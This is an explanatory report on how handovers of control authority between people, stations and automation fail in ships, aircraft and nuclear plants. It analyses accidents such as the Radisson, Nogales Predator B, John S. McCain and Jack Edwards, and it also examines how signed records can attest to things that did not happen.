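# Independent verification of handovers of control in safety-critical operations

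## What is control authority, and when has it been handed over?

Control authority is the right and the practical ability to give commands that equipment or a system will carry out. The officer on watch holds it over a ship, the pilot over an aircraft, and the control-room operator over a power plant. It seldom stays with one holder for long. It may move when a shift ends, when a ferry master walks to the side of the bridge nearer the quay, or when an automatic pilot takes the steering on the open sea and an officer takes it back near the coast. A handover is the passing of control authority from one holder (the giver) to another (the receiver), and industries that run dangerous equipment have written procedures for it.

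People can go through a handover procedure without control changing hands. In October 2024, the master of the Québec ferry Radisson crossed the bridge to a station he believed was in command, but the engine did not respond to the lever there, according to The Maritime Executive's *Failed Control Transfer Caused Ferry to Hit Dock, Injuring Two*. He lacked effective control, which belongs to whoever's commands the equipment obeys at a given moment, whatever the paperwork says. The handover record is the signature, log entry, form or database row that documents a handover. A failed transfer occurs when someone starts or records a handover but the receiver does not gain effective control. An unintended transfer is a change of effective control that nobody meant to make.

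Investigators need to know whether people signed for a transfer, only believed it had happened, or never intended it, because each case leaves different evidence. They can compare a signature with the equipment's own data. A belief may leave no document, and if nobody intended a transfer, people had no reason to check for one at the time.

The same terms apply to computer systems, where the right to give commands usually rests on a credential, which is a password, key, token or certificate that a system accepts as proof of permission. Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission or credential, and it is complete only when every system that accepted the permission or credential refuses it. Shutdown authority is the right and the practical ability to stop a system.

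### Four facts that can come apart

"Who is in control?" sounds like one question, but it has four answers:

- authorisation, or who has the right on paper;
- obedience, or whose commands the equipment obeys;
- belief, or who each party thinks is in control;
- readiness, or whether that person is in a condition to act.

A handover is complete only when authorisation, obedience, belief and readiness all point to the same holder. They can point to different holders because they change by different means and at different speeds. A roster or a signature changes authorisation in a moment. Obedience changes when a switch or software reroutes the commands. Belief depends on what people see and hear, and readiness can take some time. For example, *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, a chapter of the international code on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, forbids relieving officers to take over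 the watch until their eyes have fully adjusted to the light conditions.

Beliefs about who has control need particular care because at least two people hold them, and they may disagree. The code deals with a case where rank could mislead them. A ship's master outranks the officer of the watch and may walk onto the bridge at any time. Even with the master there, the officer remains responsible for navigation until the officer has been told specifically that the master has assumed that responsibility and both understand this.

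A machine has a stored value, sometimes a single variable in a program, instead of a belief about who is in control. That value can be wrong in the same way as a person's belief.

### Three common kinds of handover

The simplest handover is a shift change at one desk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the United States aviation regulator, sets out the steps for relieving an air traffic controller in its *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014). The relieving controller first reads the status displays, checks the equipment, listens to the radio and matches the traffic to the flight information. The outgoing controller then gives a spoken briefing on the traffic, which aircraft are in radio contact and anything abnormal that the displays do not cover, and answers questions. Next, the relieving controller states or otherwise indicates that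 he or she has assumed responsibility, and the outgoing controller releases the position and mentally notes the time. The outgoing controller stays to check for omissions and see whether the relieving controller needs help, and only then signs the relieving controller on, using the time noted earlier.

The record is therefore made late in the process, and its time comes from one person's memory. The procedure remains in force, and the FAA's *Explanation of Changes* adds a duty to display the checklist throughout the briefing. A turnover guide for United States Department of Energy facilities, reposted by Integrated Publishing, follows much the same order. The plant must be stable and the relief capable before the relief states that they have assumed responsibility and the turnover is entered in the log.

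At a single desk, there is little trouble over who controls the equipment, since it is whoever sits there with the headset on. Whether that person is ready to take over causes more trouble. SKYbrary's *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions* (2011), an alert in an online library of aviation safety, concerns incidents at a European air traffic provider in which relieving controllers had not received or absorbed the information they needed. It also repeats an earlier judgement that the vast majority of handovers go without problems, but gives no rate. SKYbrary's *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* advises relieving controllers to accept responsibility only when completely satisfied.

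A transfer between stations has a different weak point. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine Investigation Report M95W0195* describes a vessel with two identical consoles, one at each end of the wheelhouse, only one of which may be active at a time. Each has joysticks for the drives under the hull, a push-button to transfer command, and lights to mark the console in command. An operator who walks from one console to the other remains as authorised and ready as before, but the drives must now respond to the second console. The lights are there to keep the operator from being mistaken about which console the drives are responding to.

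In the remaining kind, a person hands over control to automation. Once an officer engages a ship's automatic pilot, it controls the rudder to hold a set course. *Standards regarding watchkeeping* requires the officer to check regularly that it is steering the correct course and that someone tests it manually at least once a watch. The officer must also take into account the need to station a person at the wheel and return to manual steering in good time before a hazard. The code calls it highly dangerous to let a situation develop in which an officer without assistance has to break off the lookout to take emergency action. Disengaging the automatic pilot is easy, but the person may not be ready to take over the rudder. Drivers face a similar difficulty when an automated driving system issues a transition demand, which is a request that they take over the driving.

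### Entitled, able and answerable

A ship's officer is still responsible for where the ship goes while the autopilot steers. Frank Flemisch and other researchers on human-machine systems have developed a framework for such arrangements, based on authority, ability, responsibility and control. Authority is what someone is allowed to do. Ability includes the skill to perceive, decide and act, as well as the time and tools to do so. Responsibility covers both the duty a person is assigned in advance and the account they must give afterwards. A person who has one of these three does not necessarily have the others.

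Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, define control as enough influence on a situation to bring it, or keep it, where the controlling agent prefers. If others influence the situation too strongly, a person may still have influence but no longer has control. A person who is entitled and able to control the situation must also act to have control.

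The framework also sets an order among the concepts:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The line means that nobody should have to answer for more of a task than they may control, or have permission to control more than they are able to. Its terms are not measured quantities. A failed transfer breaks this order at once. Suppose a relieving engineer signs the log while the propeller is still controlled from another station. The engineer now has permission to control the propeller and must answer for it, but cannot move it. Flemisch's group uses "authority" for the permission alone. Control authority includes both the right and the practical ability, so it covers what the group calls "authority" and "ability".

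A person can still be responsible after losing the ability to control, however. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver who could no longer perceive or steer well enough to avoid a crash, but who is still to blame for having chosen to drink before driving. By the same reasoning, a giver who hands a ship to someone plainly unfit and then leaves is still responsible. Under the watchkeeping code, an officer who has reason to believe that the relief is not capable must keep the watch and notify the master.

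Having control is separate from having permission to change who is in control. An aircraft captain can normally take over from the co-pilot at any time, while designers may allow an automated system only to propose a change. The usual rule that a human must have final authority over the automation is disputed. Inagaki and Sheridan argued in 2012 that it is correct in some contexts but not in others, because human abilities are limited and authority is tied to responsibility. The rule is a problem in emergencies too fast for human reactions, when a driver who may override the automation has more authority than ability. Designers have nonetheless accepted this because the law required that a driver could always override.

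### The failure types

If the giver and receiver both think that control has moved, or both think that it has not, they at least agree on who has it. If the giver thinks it has moved and the receiver thinks it has not, each leaves the work to the other and nobody is in control. In the reverse case both act, and both are in control if the equipment accepts commands from both.

Both parties can be sure that control has moved while the equipment still responds to the old station, which leaves the wrong party in control. Control can also move for some functions but not others. If the receiver has control of the steering but not the engine power, a person who tests only the steering will conclude that everything has moved. Finally, a receiver can be authorised, have control of the equipment and be believed by both parties to have it, but still not be ready.

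| Failure type | How the four facts disagree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in control | Each party believes that the other has control, and neither gives commands | Two pilots each think that the other is flying |
| Two in control | Each party believes that it has control, and the equipment accepts commands from both | Instructor and student push the controls in opposite directions |
| Wrong one in control | Authorisation and belief point to the receiver, but the equipment obeys someone else | A new bridge station has the officer but not the engine |
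| Only some functions moved | Belief covers every function, but the equipment obeys the receiver for some of them | The rudder responds at the new station and the engine does not |
| Control moved to someone unready | Authorisation, obedience and belief point to a receiver who cannot yet act properly | A relieving officer cannot yet see in the dark |

The types can overlap. An engine that responds to an unattended station is under the wrong station's control, and in practice nobody controls it. Unintended transfers can end in any of the same conditions but differ in how they begin.

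A station can be unready to take control because of how its controls are set, as well as because of the person operating them. The British Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Safety flyer to the shipping industry* describes a collision between the vessel Kirkella and the tug Shovette. Kirkella had a controllable-pitch propeller, on which the angle of the blades sets the thrust. The crew transferred propulsion control from the bridge to the engine control room with the clutch engaged, while the bridge pitch lever was at zero and the engine control room's lever was at 100% ahead. Kirkella's bow broke through the tug's hull and a fuel tank, and the tug partially sank. Control had moved as the crew intended, so a check limited to whether it had moved would have found nothing wrong.

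### The spoken exchange in the cockpit

Pilots who fly together hand over control with a short spoken exchange, often "you have control", answered by "I have control". The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) describes a three-step version. An instructor who wants the student to fly says, "You have the flight controls." The student replies, "I have the flight controls." The instructor then repeats, "You have the flight controls." The FAA also recommends a visual check that the other person has the controls. When control returns to the instructor, the student keeps flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls."

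The student's reply works as a readback, in which the receiver repeats what the giver handed over, by voice or electronically, so that the giver can confirm it. The instructor then repeats the reply so that the student knows it was heard. The giver must keep flying until the receiver has spoken, which guards against a gap with nobody in control. That gap is a real risk between pilots of unequal experience. *Training tip*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), warns that when something goes wrong, the junior pilot may assume, perhaps without noticing, that control has to pass to the senior one.

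The FAA introduced the exchange because misunderstandings over who was flying, particularly between students and instructors, had led to numerous accidents. Its circular calls the procedure proven but gives no accident figures from before and after its introduction. Airlines and corporate operators typically use something similar, according to the magazine Aviation Safety. This is evidence of wide acceptance, but it does not show how many accidents the procedure prevents.

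If both pilots speak and listen properly, the exchange leaves them agreeing on who is flying, and between an instructor and a student it also settles who has permission to fly. It does not ensure that the aircraft responds only to that pilot. In a training aircraft both sets of controls can be live at once, and a student who has said the right words may still be holding on. The FAA warns that an instructor who leaves a student on the controls "may not have full and effective control", since anxious students can be very strong. In AOPA's *You have the flight controls*, an examiner describes a candidate whose hands and feet crept back during preparations for a stall exercise, until the examiner could feel his inputs again. The candidate never completely let go, and he did not do well in the exam. The exchange also cannot establish that a pilot is ready to take over, because a pilot can say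 "I have the flight controls" without understanding what the aircraft is doing.

The visual check partly closes the gap, since hands on a control column are better evidence than a spoken statement. Two further checks directly test whose commands the equipment obeys. In a response test, the receiver gives a small command and observes the equipment's reaction, which shows that the receiver has effective control. A release test checks that the giver's commands no longer have any effect. The examiner's candidate would have failed a release test, whatever he had said. The two people making the exchange can do all of these checks themselves. In concurrent verification, a second person watches the act as it happens and can stop it. In independent verification, a second qualified person checks the actual condition, separately from the first person's act and without relying on that person's word.

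## What happened when crews believed control had moved and it had not?

The spoken exchange suits two pilots who sit side by side and can see each other's hands. On a ship's bridge or in the ground station of an unmanned aircraft, control often moves between consoles electronically, and one person may work both ends of the transfer. With nobody to answer "I have control", that person has to tell from lights, displays or the equipment's behaviour whether the transfer has worked.

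Investigators have reconstructed four accidents in which crews were mistaken about a transfer of control. The master of the Radisson believed that control had moved when it had not. On the US destroyer John S. McCain and the supply vessel Jack Edwards, control had moved without the people steering knowing it. A pilot flying an unmanned aircraft near Nogales, Arizona, moved control to another console as he intended, but a lever on that console was set to cut off the engine's fuel.

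### The Radisson: a transfer that did not go through

The Radisson, a passenger and car ferry from 1954, serves as the relief vessel between Québec and Lévis each spring and autumn. On its old bridge, chains joined the propulsion levers at the three control stations, so moving one lever moved them all. In autumn 2022 the owner replaced the engine and the bridge controls, and the levers no longer move together. To take command at a station, an officer must now first set its lever to roughly match the lever at the station in control, according to The Maritime Executive's account of the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's findings.

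On 18 October 2024 the ferry finished loading at Lévis at about 17:18 and left for Québec with 94 passengers and nine crew. The crossing can take as little as eight minutes. The master had command at the starboard station, but the ferry would berth with its port side to the wharf. About a minute after departure, he started a transfer to the port station and walked across, believing from then on that the port lever controlled the engine. The indicator lights were small and hard to see in sunlight, and no sound indicated whether the transfer had finished. He tried the port lever about three minutes later, to slow down for the wharf.

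By then, shortly after 17:22, the ferry Radisson was making about 10 knots. The engine did not respond. The corner where two wharves meet was roughly 250 metres ahead, less than a minute away at that speed. The bridge team tried to take control at the other two stations and failed. Another vessel was moored in the ferry's path, and the master, who could still steer, turned to port to avoid it. Seconds before 17:24, the ferry struck the corner at 6.3 knots.

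The impact injured four passengers and one crew member. One passenger fell down a ladderway and was seriously injured, and the chief engineer fell backward into an electrical panel. The Maritime Executive's headline reports two people injured, but its text and Le Carrefour de Québec's *Le chiffre du jour* (2026) both report five.

It is unclear which station controlled the engine in that last minute. If the starboard station had kept command, the crew should have been able to slow the ferry from there, but they could not. The owner has since installed an alarm that sounds while a transfer is in progress, which suggests that a transfer on this ship can start without finishing. An unmatched lever could have caused that, although The Maritime Executive does not report the levers' positions.

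The crew first reported a "total failure" of the engine's bridge control system, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation M24C0256*, a notice from early in the inquiry. A week after the accident, the ferry's owner, Société des traversiers du Québec (2024), attributed it to a series of factors that had prevented the transfer of control.

The company had written a procedure for the new controls, but the investigators found that it did not tell crews enough to complete a transfer or check that one had worked. A risk assessment had rated hitting a wharf as a high hazard, and the company planned to deal with it by training bridge crews on the new system. The investigators found no record of training specific to that system, and the general familiarisation for new crew did not cover transfers. Crews already knew of the problem because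 transfers had failed in spring 2024, and one of those failures had also ended with the ferry striking a dock. They had asked for changes including clearer instructions and a third person on the bridge, but the company had made none of them by October.

The ferry was due back in service eight days after the accident. The Société des traversiers du Québec said that it had optimised the transfer system, added sound signals and taken every measure necessary to avoid a similar incident. It also posted the procedure at each station, rearranged the port station's panels to match the other two, and temporarily put a third crew member on the bridge. In November 2025, another transfer of engine control failed and the Radisson hit a dock again.

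One repeat is not enough to tell whether the measures made failures rarer, because that would require a count of the transfers that succeeded in between. But none of the measures made the levers move together again, and an alarm and a posted procedure still depend on the crew to notice an unfinished transfer and know how to finish it.

### Nogales: a transfer to a console with the wrong settings

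Making officers match the levers first guards against accidents like the Kirkella's, which hit a tug after control passed to a station whose lever stood at 100% ahead. A similar mismatch brought down an unmanned aircraft before dawn on 25 April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the aircraft, a Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan, and used it to patrol the border with Mexico. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it by data link from a ground station at an Arizona airfield.

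The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent worked the aircraft's camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could switch control of the aircraft to the second. The levers on the two consoles looked the same, but their functions depended on which console had control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, described the "condition lever" in a letter to CBP, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007):

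| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris where it is |
| Aft | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The lever on the camera console usually sat in the middle, where it held the camera's iris steady. If that console took control of the aircraft with the lever still in the middle, the engine would stop immediately. The pilot's checklist for a frozen console therefore included moving the lever forward before switching control.

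During the patrol the first console froze. The pilot phoned his former instructor, who was in a building across the ramp, on his mobile. He did not consult the checklist, although it was at the console. He told investigators that he had been in a hurry and had not matched the controls, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007). The procedure also called for a pilot at each console before the switch, and CBP used an avionics technician for the second position. One was in the ground station, but the pilot moved to the second console himself. When he switched control, the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

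The pilot now had effective control of the aircraft but could not tell that he did. He saw that it was not holding altitude but did not know why. The main display on the second console was not showing engine data, because camera operators did not normally need them. A lower display normally showed engine warnings, but mixed them with other highlighted warnings in no order of priority. The system used the same tone for every fault. He found it hard to judge whether the second console had frozen too, though recorded data later showed that it had not. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly.

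With the engine stopped, the aircraft switched to battery power and shut down its satellite link and its transponder, the device that reports its identity and altitude to air traffic controllers. The pilot then started the lost-link profile, a programmed route that the aircraft flies on its own when the data link fails. This gave control to the automation, which could not restart the engine. The aircraft began to follow the route, but it sank below the ground station's line of sight, and attempts to restore the link failed. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, but no one was injured.

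The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the ground station. CBP's approval for the pilot required an instructor to be there. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists the repeated console failures, the manufacturer's maintenance and CBP's weak oversight as factors.

The console's design arguably deserves more weight. In July 2004, a similar Coast Guard aircraft's fuel cut off after its crew switched operating positions, and the engine stopped, though the crew restarted it. The Nogales pilot had flown 519 hours on an earlier Predator model that had no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. The design required him to remember, in an emergency, that an unfamiliar lever in its normal position was about to change function. In its letter, the NTSB describes the double function as an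 unsafe condition if crews do not follow the procedure, and asks for a modification that would prevent accidental engine shutdowns.

The consoles had also frozen nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the accident. CBP and General Atomics had come to accept the freezes as routine and cleared them by turning the power off and on. The flight was due to leave at 17:00, but the crew initially could not connect the aircraft to the first console, according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. To deal with the last fault before launch, staff swapped the main processor boards between the two consoles. The NTSB pointed out that this could just move the fault to the backup.

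### Should the system refuse a mismatched transfer?

One proposal after the Nogales crash was to block the switch between consoles whenever their levers disagreed. The NTSB could not judge how well this worked, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details it asked for.

The Radisson's controls had a similar condition, and its accident shows the danger of blocking a transfer. The block protects the engine from a sudden unwanted command, but it leaves the person at the new station without control. If the refusal is hard to see or hear, that person discovers it only when they give the next command. The trouble at Nogales began at the moment of the switch, but on the Radisson it stayed hidden until the ferry was close to the wharf. Moving the port lever slightly in mid-river would have exposed it. A block therefore needs an unmistakable signal that the transfer has not gone through.

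A check that can block a transfer of control may also need an override. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Maritime inquiry MO-2024-204* (2026) covers the grounding of the New Zealand ferry Aratere near Picton on 21 June 2024. On that ship, steering control could move between consoles only if their rudder settings were within two degrees of each other, unless the crew used a "force takeover" function. Marine Link reports that the bridge team had received no training on either the condition or the override. An override is little help if the crew do not know it exists or do not realise that mismatched settings are blocking the transfer.

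### The John S. McCain: more moved than the crew intended

On 21 August 2017 the John S. McCain was approaching Singapore through a busy strait. The helmsman was having difficulty handling both the steering and the engine thrust, so the commanding officer ordered the crew to give control of the thrust to a second sailor at the neighbouring station. While they were doing this, control of the steering moved to that station too. The helmsman believed he still had it, and when his wheel had no effect, he reported a loss of steering.

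The transfer of thrust control also went wrong. The destroyer had two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle on a touch screen, and the throttles were not linked. When ordered to slow down, the second sailor slowed only the port shaft, believing he was slowing both. The uneven thrust pushed the ship further to port, across the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The crew regained control of the steering at a station in the stern, but too late to prevent a collision. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, and ten sailors died.

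The sailors had been ordered to transfer only one function, but the steering was in a backup manual mode that let one station take it without any action by the station that held it. This removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. The crew's written procedure did not describe how to make the transfer. In its 2019 report on the collision, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It named the backup mode as a contributing factor.

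### The Jack Edwards: 57 seconds at the wrong console

The Jack Edwards, a 278-foot vessel that supplies offshore oil and gas platforms, had one bridge console facing forward for ordinary navigation and another facing aft for work close to piers and platforms. To take control at either console, an officer pressed its takeover button twice or selected takeover on a touch screen. An emergency button under a protective cover needed only one press. All of these controls were at the receiving console, so an officer could take command there while a colleague was still steering at the other.

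On the night of 17 March 2024, the vessel was heading into Georgetown, Guyana, with the second mate steering from the forward console. The vessel kept veering to port, and at 22:49 he put the rudders hard to starboard, then told the master he could no longer keep control. The chief mate took over at the same console. This first handover worked. The rudders responded to the chief mate's orders, though the starboard one lagged.

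The NTSB's *Collision between Offshore Supply Vessel Jack Edwards and Cargo Vessel Julie C* (2025) reconstructs the next two and a half minutes from voice recordings and data the vessel's operator collected on shore. At 22:50:41 the chief mate ordered the tunnel thrusters, propellers set crosswise in the hull to help a ship turn, and the second mate went to the aft console to start them. Shortly afterwards, control of the rudders and engines shifted to that console. The main propellers went to zero thrust, and the vessel slowed and began turning to port.

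At about the same time, the second mate said he did not know how to start the thrusters and was worried about doing something wrong. The chief mate had the rudder lever hard over to starboard and reported that he was losing his heading. The chief mate believed he was steering, and the second mate did not know that the console in front of him now controlled the ship.

The master worked out what had probably happened, went to the forward console and pressed the emergency button, which brought control back after 57 seconds. At 22:52:16 he told the chief mate that control was back. The outbound cargo ship Julie C struck the Jack Edwards 63 seconds later. During that time the chief mate was still unsure whether the rudders would respond, and he tried to steer with the engines instead. Two people on the Jack Edwards suffered minor injuries, and the damage to the two ships came to about $1 million.

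The explanation of how control shifted is partly inference. The NTSB thought accidental contact unlikely because each method of taking control required deliberate steps. It concluded that the second mate had probably pressed or selected a takeover control on purpose without understanding what it did. He had little experience with touch screens like those on the Jack Edwards, and he later could not find the general alarm button.

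The steering was already faulty, so the vessel might have collided anyway. On 16 March the chief mate wrote in the watch change form that the steering seemed to be off and that the vessel needed about 8 degrees of starboard rudder to go straight. The master told him that this was normal for the Jack Edwards. Shipyard staff had also said that the frequent steering alarms were normal, and the officers on the bridge did not tell the chief engineer about the steering problem. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with this acceptance of a degraded steering system.

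Still, the chief mate had brought the vessel back on course by steering hard against the fault, and he could no longer do that once control moved to the other console. The NTSB found that the transfer kept him from acting immediately to avoid the collision, and it included a "mistaken transfer" of the steering and engine controls in the probable cause. It also noted that the company's procedures and the master's standing orders required the tunnel thrusters to be running before the vessel entered a channel. If the crew had followed them, the second mate would have had no reason to go to the aft console.

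### Why a lost transfer looks like a breakdown

On all three ships, someone first described the problem as a fault in the ship or a loss of heading. Someone on the Radisson reported a failed control system, the McCain's helmsman reported a loss of steering, and the chief mate of the Jack Edwards said he was losing his heading with the rudder hard over. In 2024, the crew of HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy ship, similarly mistook the effects of an engaged autopilot for a thruster failure.

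The mistake is understandable, because a lever at a station without control feels the same to the person holding it as a lever connected to a broken engine. On the Jack Edwards, the real steering fault made the confusion worse. The vessel had been turning to port all evening and now turned to port again, so the only new sign was the loss of thrust. At Nogales, one console had already frozen, which gave the pilot reason to suspect the second.

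Crews need to distinguish a breakdown from a failed transfer of control quickly because the remedies differ. A crew that suspects a breakdown may start emergency procedures or try to restart machinery when pressing a takeover button would be enough. The master of the Jack Edwards solved the problem within a minute because he thought about where the second mate was standing. The operator's monitoring data included which console had control, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this alerted the chief mate.

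### Where the four accidents fit

The Radisson and Nogales transfers were intentional. The McCain's crew meant to transfer control of the thrust but not the steering, and nobody on the Jack Edwards meant to transfer any control.

| Accident | What the crew believed | What the equipment obeyed | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radisson | The port station controlled the engine | None of the levers the crew tried | Failed transfer that left nobody in control of the engine |
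| Nogales | The pilot had switched consoles, but then doubted that the second one worked | The second console, with its lever set to cut the fuel | Control moved to a console that was not ready |
| John S. McCain | The helmsman had the steering, and the second sailor was slowing both shafts | The second station for steering, and separate throttles for the two shafts | Unintended transfer of steering, which left the wrong station in control |
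| Jack Edwards | The forward console had the steering and engines | The aft console | Unintended transfer that left the wrong console in control |

The Jack Edwards also had nobody in control for those 57 seconds, because nobody was deliberately steering from the aft console. The Radisson's master could still steer and lacked control only of the engine.

In all four accidents the people at the controls acted on belief alone. None of the investigators' accounts mentions a signature, form or log entry by the crew saying that control had been transferred. The Jack Edwards had a written handover record, the watch change form, but it concerned the change of watch the day before the accident, and its remark about the steering was correct. At Nogales the pilot did not use the available checklist.

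Machines recorded two of the transfers, and investigators used the data to establish what had happened. The Predator's data confirmed that the second console's lever was in the fuel cut-off position at the moment of the switch, and the monitoring data from the Jack Edwards showed which console had control and for how long. However, nobody had recorded the conversations inside the Nogales ground station or the pilot's telephone calls after the aircraft disappeared from radar. The NTSB asked CBP to record and keep such conversations in future.

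## How can a signed procedure record something that did not happen?

None of the four crews had signed anything to confirm that control had moved. Power plants, armed forces, railways and hospitals do ask people to sign, often several times for one job, but investigators there have found signatures for events that did not happen.

Much of the evidence comes from maintenance. A technician who returns a pump to service after a test is the giver in a handover, because the operators must be able to command the pump again. If the technician signs for the return but leaves a valve closed, the operators have a signed record that they control the pump, but they cannot use it to move water.

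### What a signature can mean

Suppose a form has the line "Valve 12 open" with a space for initials. Four honest people could each initial it for a different reason, and each reason supports a different conclusion about the valve.

| What the signer means | What it establishes if the signer is honest | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| I was told | Somebody said that the valve was open | That person was mistaken |
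| I gave the command | The signer turned the wheel or pressed the button | The valve did not respond |
| I saw the result | The valve looked open at that moment | The signer looked at the wrong valve, or someone closed it later |
| I accept responsibility | Who must answer for the valve | Anything about the valve itself |

Forms rarely state what a signature on them means. In its plant inspections, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that some plants needed clearer language about what staff must complete before signing off a section of a procedure (*Information Notice No. 84-51*, 1984).

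A signature for a test is especially easy to misread. At Arkansas Nuclear One, three successive quarterly tests of a station battery in 1982 and 1983 found values outside the permitted limits, and nobody corrected them. The procedures listed the limits but did not label them as pass-or-fail values, and were vague about what to do if a reading exceeded them. A tester could truthfully sign such a sheet to confirm taking the readings, and a supervisor could take the signature to mean that the battery was fit for use.

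A single signature covers even more in a shift handover. *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013) quotes official British guidance that divides the handover into three parts: the outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange information, and the incoming staff cross-check it as they assume responsibility. If the incoming person signs without cross-checking, "I accept responsibility" is still true, and a later reader cannot tell that the cross-check was skipped.

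### How false records come about

The simplest way to make a false record is to sign it too early. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) of the US Army War College relay a colonel's account of a brigade commander who had to submit a situation report every Friday. The battalions therefore wrote theirs on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday. These deadlines forced the companies to describe events that had not yet happened, and everyone up to the battalion commander knew that the company reports were inaccurate. The same can happen with a single step in a procedure. A technician who has the form at hand may initial the step for a valve two floors below, intending to go down next, and then take a phone call instead.

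Other people sign too late, filling in a page of steps from memory at the end of a job. A person who has opened the same valve after fifty tests can easily picture opening it after the fifty-first, even if they did not. Batch signing saves time and feels harmless because the steps were almost always done.

Routine logs carry a similar risk. At the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California, operators made log entries about a diesel generator and a high-pressure injection pump without checking that they were accurate. In February 1982 the generator was out of action for 29 hours and, soon afterwards, the pump for 66 hours, both without the control room knowing. The NRC thought the inaccurate entries were a major contributor.

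A wrong belief can also survive several handovers. On 12-hour shifts the same two people often relieve each other, which makes them more likely to keep a shared understanding of the plant. But Wilkinson and Lardner note that if one briefs the other wrongly, the other may repeat the mistake at the next handover without either of them questioning it. Each may then sign in good faith for what the other said.

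Signing for a colleague removes even that basis. One captain told Wong and Gerras about a squad of nine soldiers who each had to complete online training. There were too few computers, so the squad picked its smartest member, who took the training nine times and produced nine certificates. Each certificate recorded a real pass, but eight of them named soldiers who had not taken the training.

A person who checks before signing can also be misled by an indicator that shows the command instead of the result. The best-known example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel went out when the electrical signal holding a relief valve open was switched off, but the valve had stuck open. Operators believed for more than two hours that it was shut while the reactor lost cooling water through it. Anyone who had signed "relief valve closed" because the light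 was out would have confirmed only that the signal was off. People usually make such errors in good faith, because they are checking the indicator the designers gave them.

The wording of a form can have the same effect as a misleading light. Words such as "restored", "reconnected" and "transferred" name the purpose of a job, so a person who has done the job may sign without checking whether it worked. Tags on equipment can also show what someone meant to do rather than what he did. At Turkey Point in Florida in April 1983, an operator received two tags and an instruction to verify that valves in some new steam lines were shut. He hung the tags on the older lines, whose valves were closed. Those lines fed two emergency feedwater pumps that the running reactor required, and the third pump was already out for maintenance. According to the NRC, the operator himself noticed the error five days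 later.

Finally, people sign statements they know to be untrue. US Army rules require a supervisor to counsel each officer within the first 30 days of a rating period and every quarter after that. Three people initial or digitally sign a form to confirm that the counseling took place. Wong and Gerras report that the quarterly sessions very rarely happen, and that tens of thousands of these forms are submitted each year with false information. Officers invent the dates and make sure none falls on a weekend.

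### Why honest people sign

Army officers had to sign for more work than they could do. A 2002 War College study found that company commanders had 297 days of mandatory training to fit into 256 available training days. Even a commander who did nothing else would have fallen 41 days short. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies in the deployment cycle could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks.

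Commanders could seldom report the shortfall. One officer explained that a commander who truthfully reported 85% would stand out, since every other commander had reported full compliance. Many recipients did not believe the figures either. Pentagon staff officers told Wong and Gerras that they knew the data were wrong, and one said he used to submit such data himself.

Wong and Gerras attribute the officers' easy conscience to ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer who signs for a counselling session that never took place may feel uneasy the first time. After many repetitions, signing becomes a way of getting through the bureaucracy. Euphemisms such as "checking the box" contribute to this fading, as does distance from the superior. Most officers would be very uncomfortable telling a superior in person that a unit had finished training when it had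 not, but would find it easier to tick a box on a list. Wong and Gerras argue that a digital signature adds more distance than a handwritten one.

The officers also thought their false reports were justified, because they regarded many requirements as pointless or believed they were protecting their soldiers. In one case, a roadside bomb wounded a platoon leader and his replacement during a relief in place, the handover of an area from one unit to another. A captain admitted changing a distance in the brain-injury report because an accurate figure might have forced an evacuation and left the platoon without a leader during the handover.

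American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan rated the readiness of the local forces they worked with on a scale from red to green. A colonel said that ratings fell to red when a new American unit arrived and rose again by the time it was ready to leave. The ratings thus reflected the timing of handovers more than the readiness of the local forces. Incoming commanders had an incentive to record a poor start, and outgoing commanders had a good result to sign for.

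All this is evidence that such practices exist and that officers recognise them, but it does not show how often they occur. Wong and Gerras held group discussions with scores of officers at several bases and in the Pentagon, and did not compare a sample of forms with what had happened. Their claim that officers routinely lie also covers acts ranging from a careless tick to a falsified medical report. An operator who signs for a reactor valve may take more care than an officer who signs for a training course. Several officers did distinguish reports that mattered from those that did not, and said that they were accurate and prompt when requesting casualty evacuation. But they disagreed about which reports mattered. Some thought it acceptable not to report an accidental weapon discharge, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline.

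### Three Mile Island: the closed feedwater valves

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost its normal supply of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor through the steam generators. The emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, as designed, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve in each of the two supply lines was closed. An operator discovered this about eight minutes into the accident and opened the valves. In this report's terms, the control room could operate the pumps but did not have effective control of the emergency water.

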